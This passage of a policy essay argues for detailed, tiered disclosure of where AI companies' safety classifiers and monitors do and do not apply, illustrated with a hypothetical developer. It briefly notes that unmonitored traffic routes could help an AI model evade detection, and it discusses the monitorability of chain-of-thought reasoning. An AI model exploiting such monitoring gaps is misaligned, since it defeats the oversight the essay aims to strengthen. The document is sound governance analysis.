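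**Reporting exemptions by number.** A count lets readers see whether an exemption is rare or covers a large part of the business. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report how many people have each level of access to internal models, but mainly to regulators in confidence, because details of access can help a malicious insider. As with exempt customers, that risk is a better reason to withhold names than totals, although the total for a very small group might help someone identify its members. For such a group, the company could publish a range, such as "fewer than 20 organisations".

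A count of exempt users can mislead, because one careless laboratory may be a bigger risk than 50 careful ones. A company could also lower the count by reclassifying some users, so the count should include everyone whose requests skip the control, even if the company doesn't call them exempt. Requests from Anthropic's contractors, for example, skipped the control.

A good disclosure should correct past reports when a gap is found, as Anthropic did in August when it revised its February 2026 risk rating. Another company might prefer to leave the old report alone and put the right information in its next one, since readers expect old documents to become outdated. A correction could also be used as evidence against the company in court, for example under California's SB 53.

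However, readers can learn from an update what is true now, but they need a correction to learn what was untrue when they relied on it. Suppose a hospital chose Wren 4 in June because of its classifier, and Fennimore finds in November that the classifier had never run on the hospital's account. Even if Fennimore has already fixed the problem, the hospital needs to know about it so that it can review five months of use. The EU's Code requires a changelog with each updated report, describing how and why the report has changed, but its rules on updates do not explicitly require the company to say that the old version was wrong.

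Fennimore could add a dated note at the top of the old statement, with a link to the new version. It shouldn't rewrite the old statement, because that would hide the mistake. It would need to add notes only for errors that could have changed a reader's decision, which keeps the work manageable. Publishing a correction carries legal risk, but a company that knowingly leaves a serious error uncorrected would find it harder to argue that it acted in good faith.

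### Objections to detailed disclosure

The most serious objection is that these details could help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues respond by comparing disclosure to open-source software. Critics once argued that publishing code would help attackers, but it also let more people find flaws and helped developers fix them faster. The researchers would therefore publish a safeguard's design, its evaluation methods and the general hazards, but withhold the exact prompts that defeat it and the thresholds that trigger it.

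Coverage gaps are only partly comparable to flaws in open-source software. Exploiting a software flaw usually takes some skill, while sending a request through a route where the classifier is off takes none. But a company can often close such a route by changing a setting, which may be quicker than repairing a flaw. Fennimore therefore discloses that a gap exists, gives a date for closing it and waits until then to describe the route. Without a date, a company could withhold the description indefinitely by never closing the gap.

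Keeping a limit secret also improves security much more in some cases than in others. Anyone can discover that Wren 3 has no classifier by asking it a few questions, so hiding this would mislead customers and barely slow down an attacker. It is harder for outsiders to discover which kinds of internal traffic a company hardly monitors, and publishing that could help an employee or an AI model avoid detection. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues say that companies can usually describe alignment training without exposing a weakness, but need to be more careful when describing the safeguards that catch particular violations.

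Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information about coverage. A list of the products on which a classifier runs reveals little about how the company built it, and competitors can often work out the list by using the products. Traffic figures are more sensitive because they may reveal sales. For example, Fennimore's entry shows rivals that 6% of Wren 4 requests come through its cloud partner. If this were commercially important, Fennimore could publish a range and give regulators the exact figure. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar approach to information on computing power, which could reveal a company's research plans. Companies would publish high-level summaries and share the details only with regulators or with outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements.

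Detailed statements could also overwhelm readers, since a company with eight important controls would have to publish 80 entries. But most readers wouldn't need them all. A customer mainly needs the entries for the product it buys, and its purchasing system could extract them if the company publishes the statement in machine-readable form. Delaney and colleagues would also let the depth of a report depend on how much the risk has grown since the last one, so a routine quarterly report could largely reaffirm earlier conclusions.

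When a disclosure splits the information by control, a reader may not notice that the same users are exempt from several controls. For example, some vetted security teams at Anthropic can use Mythos 5.2 with fewer blocks and no stored conversations. The entry on exemptions should list which protections remain for each group, as Fennimore's does.

The next objection is that a statement may soon become out of date. The proposals set different deadlines for keeping reports current.

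| Proposal | Update after an important change | Regular update |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's chapter of the EU Code | Within a reasonable time, but before release if the company has deliberately changed a model on the market | Every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Charnock and colleagues | At each significant change in internal use | Every 90 days |
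| Delaney and colleagues | Within 14 days if the change undermines the safety case | Every three months |
| Sidhpurwala and colleagues | With each new version of the system | Automatic, as part of building and releasing the software |

A company can't promptly report a change it doesn't know about, so Anthropic's contractor gap would not have triggered an update under any of these rules. Regular updates help only if the company checks its coverage each time. If each check finds every open gap, then on average a gap stays undetected for half the interval between checks. The hypothetical company from earlier, which creates two gaps a year, would average 0.5 undetected gaps if it checked every six months and 0.25 if it checked every three.

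Automation could make the interval much shorter. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose generating the card from the company's own systems. An automated check could then block a release if, for example, the card listed a hazard without recording what the company had done about it. The same check could block a product whose card had no entry for classifier coverage. But a card generated from software settings would show only designed coverage, so it would also need counts from live traffic to show deployed coverage.

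### Candid companies and silent rivals

The last objection is that honest companies are punished for disclosing problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a recent case. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which monitors can read for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. The disclosure attracted heavy scrutiny, including questions from Senator Chris Van Hollen to OpenAI's chief executive, which a company that had never measured the problem would have avoided.

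Davies and Bearman see some benefit in the scrutiny, since it gives companies a reason to keep their models easy to monitor. They also note that OpenAI released the model anyway, so embarrassment alone may not be enough. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also candid about similar difficulties with their own models.

Disclosure varies a great deal between companies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found for safeguards and monitoring. Reporting is especially thin for models that anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) looked for five categories of safeguard in these models' documentation and found little reporting. None of the technical reports it examined mentioned releasing the model in stages or ways to trace where a copy came from.

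A common format would make omissions easier to spot. If every company used the same ten fields, a rival that disclosed nothing about exemptions would leave a blank where Fennimore gave a number. Samadi gives little or no credit for information that a company hasn't reported, and partial credit if the company explains what it withheld and why. Regulators and large customers could treat blanks similarly, for example by assuming that a classifier does not run on any product the company hasn't named.

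Companies should be able to report more than they do now. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported all five, but that each indicator had been reported by at least one developer. They argue that shared reporting could also help companies that want to keep their models easy to monitor but fear that competitors won't take on the same burden. The same argument applies to reporting coverage, as long as enough customers or regulators insist on the format. If they don't, a company that leaves the fields blank may well attract less criticism than one that completes them.

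### Public summaries and confidential reports

Most of these proposals handle sensitive information through tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and regulators or auditors get a fuller report. Under the EU's Code, companies give the AI Office an unredacted model report, except where national security law requires redactions. They publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. Delaney and colleagues would cover insider threats in a separate confidential annex, for the same reason that companies rarely publish the results of attempts to break into their own systems.

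Fennimore could publish all ten fields and give regulators a longer, confidential version of some of them. That version would name the exempt organisations, describe the open gap, and include the test requests and the traffic counts for each route. Business customers may need a version in between. Barrett and colleagues studied an invented robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots. Such a customer's own safety argument would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers do not currently provide one.

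With tiered disclosure, the public can't check what the company has withheld. People outside the company can't tell whether a redaction protects a real secret or hides an embarrassing fact. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report faced this problem with the incident that the company redacted in full.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check, among other things, whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information from the report, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the removals affected their conclusions.

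This replaces trust in the company with trust in the evaluator, which is an improvement only if the evaluator has enough access and time. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in 2026, they had six days on site and could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Regulators may also lack the staff to use what they receive. When the European Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led drafting of its safety chapter endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

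Tiered disclosure could also make misleading statements easier to defend. A company might tell the regulator that its classifier doesn't cover a large group of users, tell the public that "our models are protected by classifiers", and argue that it has disclosed the limit. To prevent this, the public summary should not imply wider coverage than the confidential report supports, and the evaluator who has read both should have to confirm that it doesn't. Fennimore may have good reason not to name the route that skips its classifier, but it still shouldn't claim that every request goes through the classifier.
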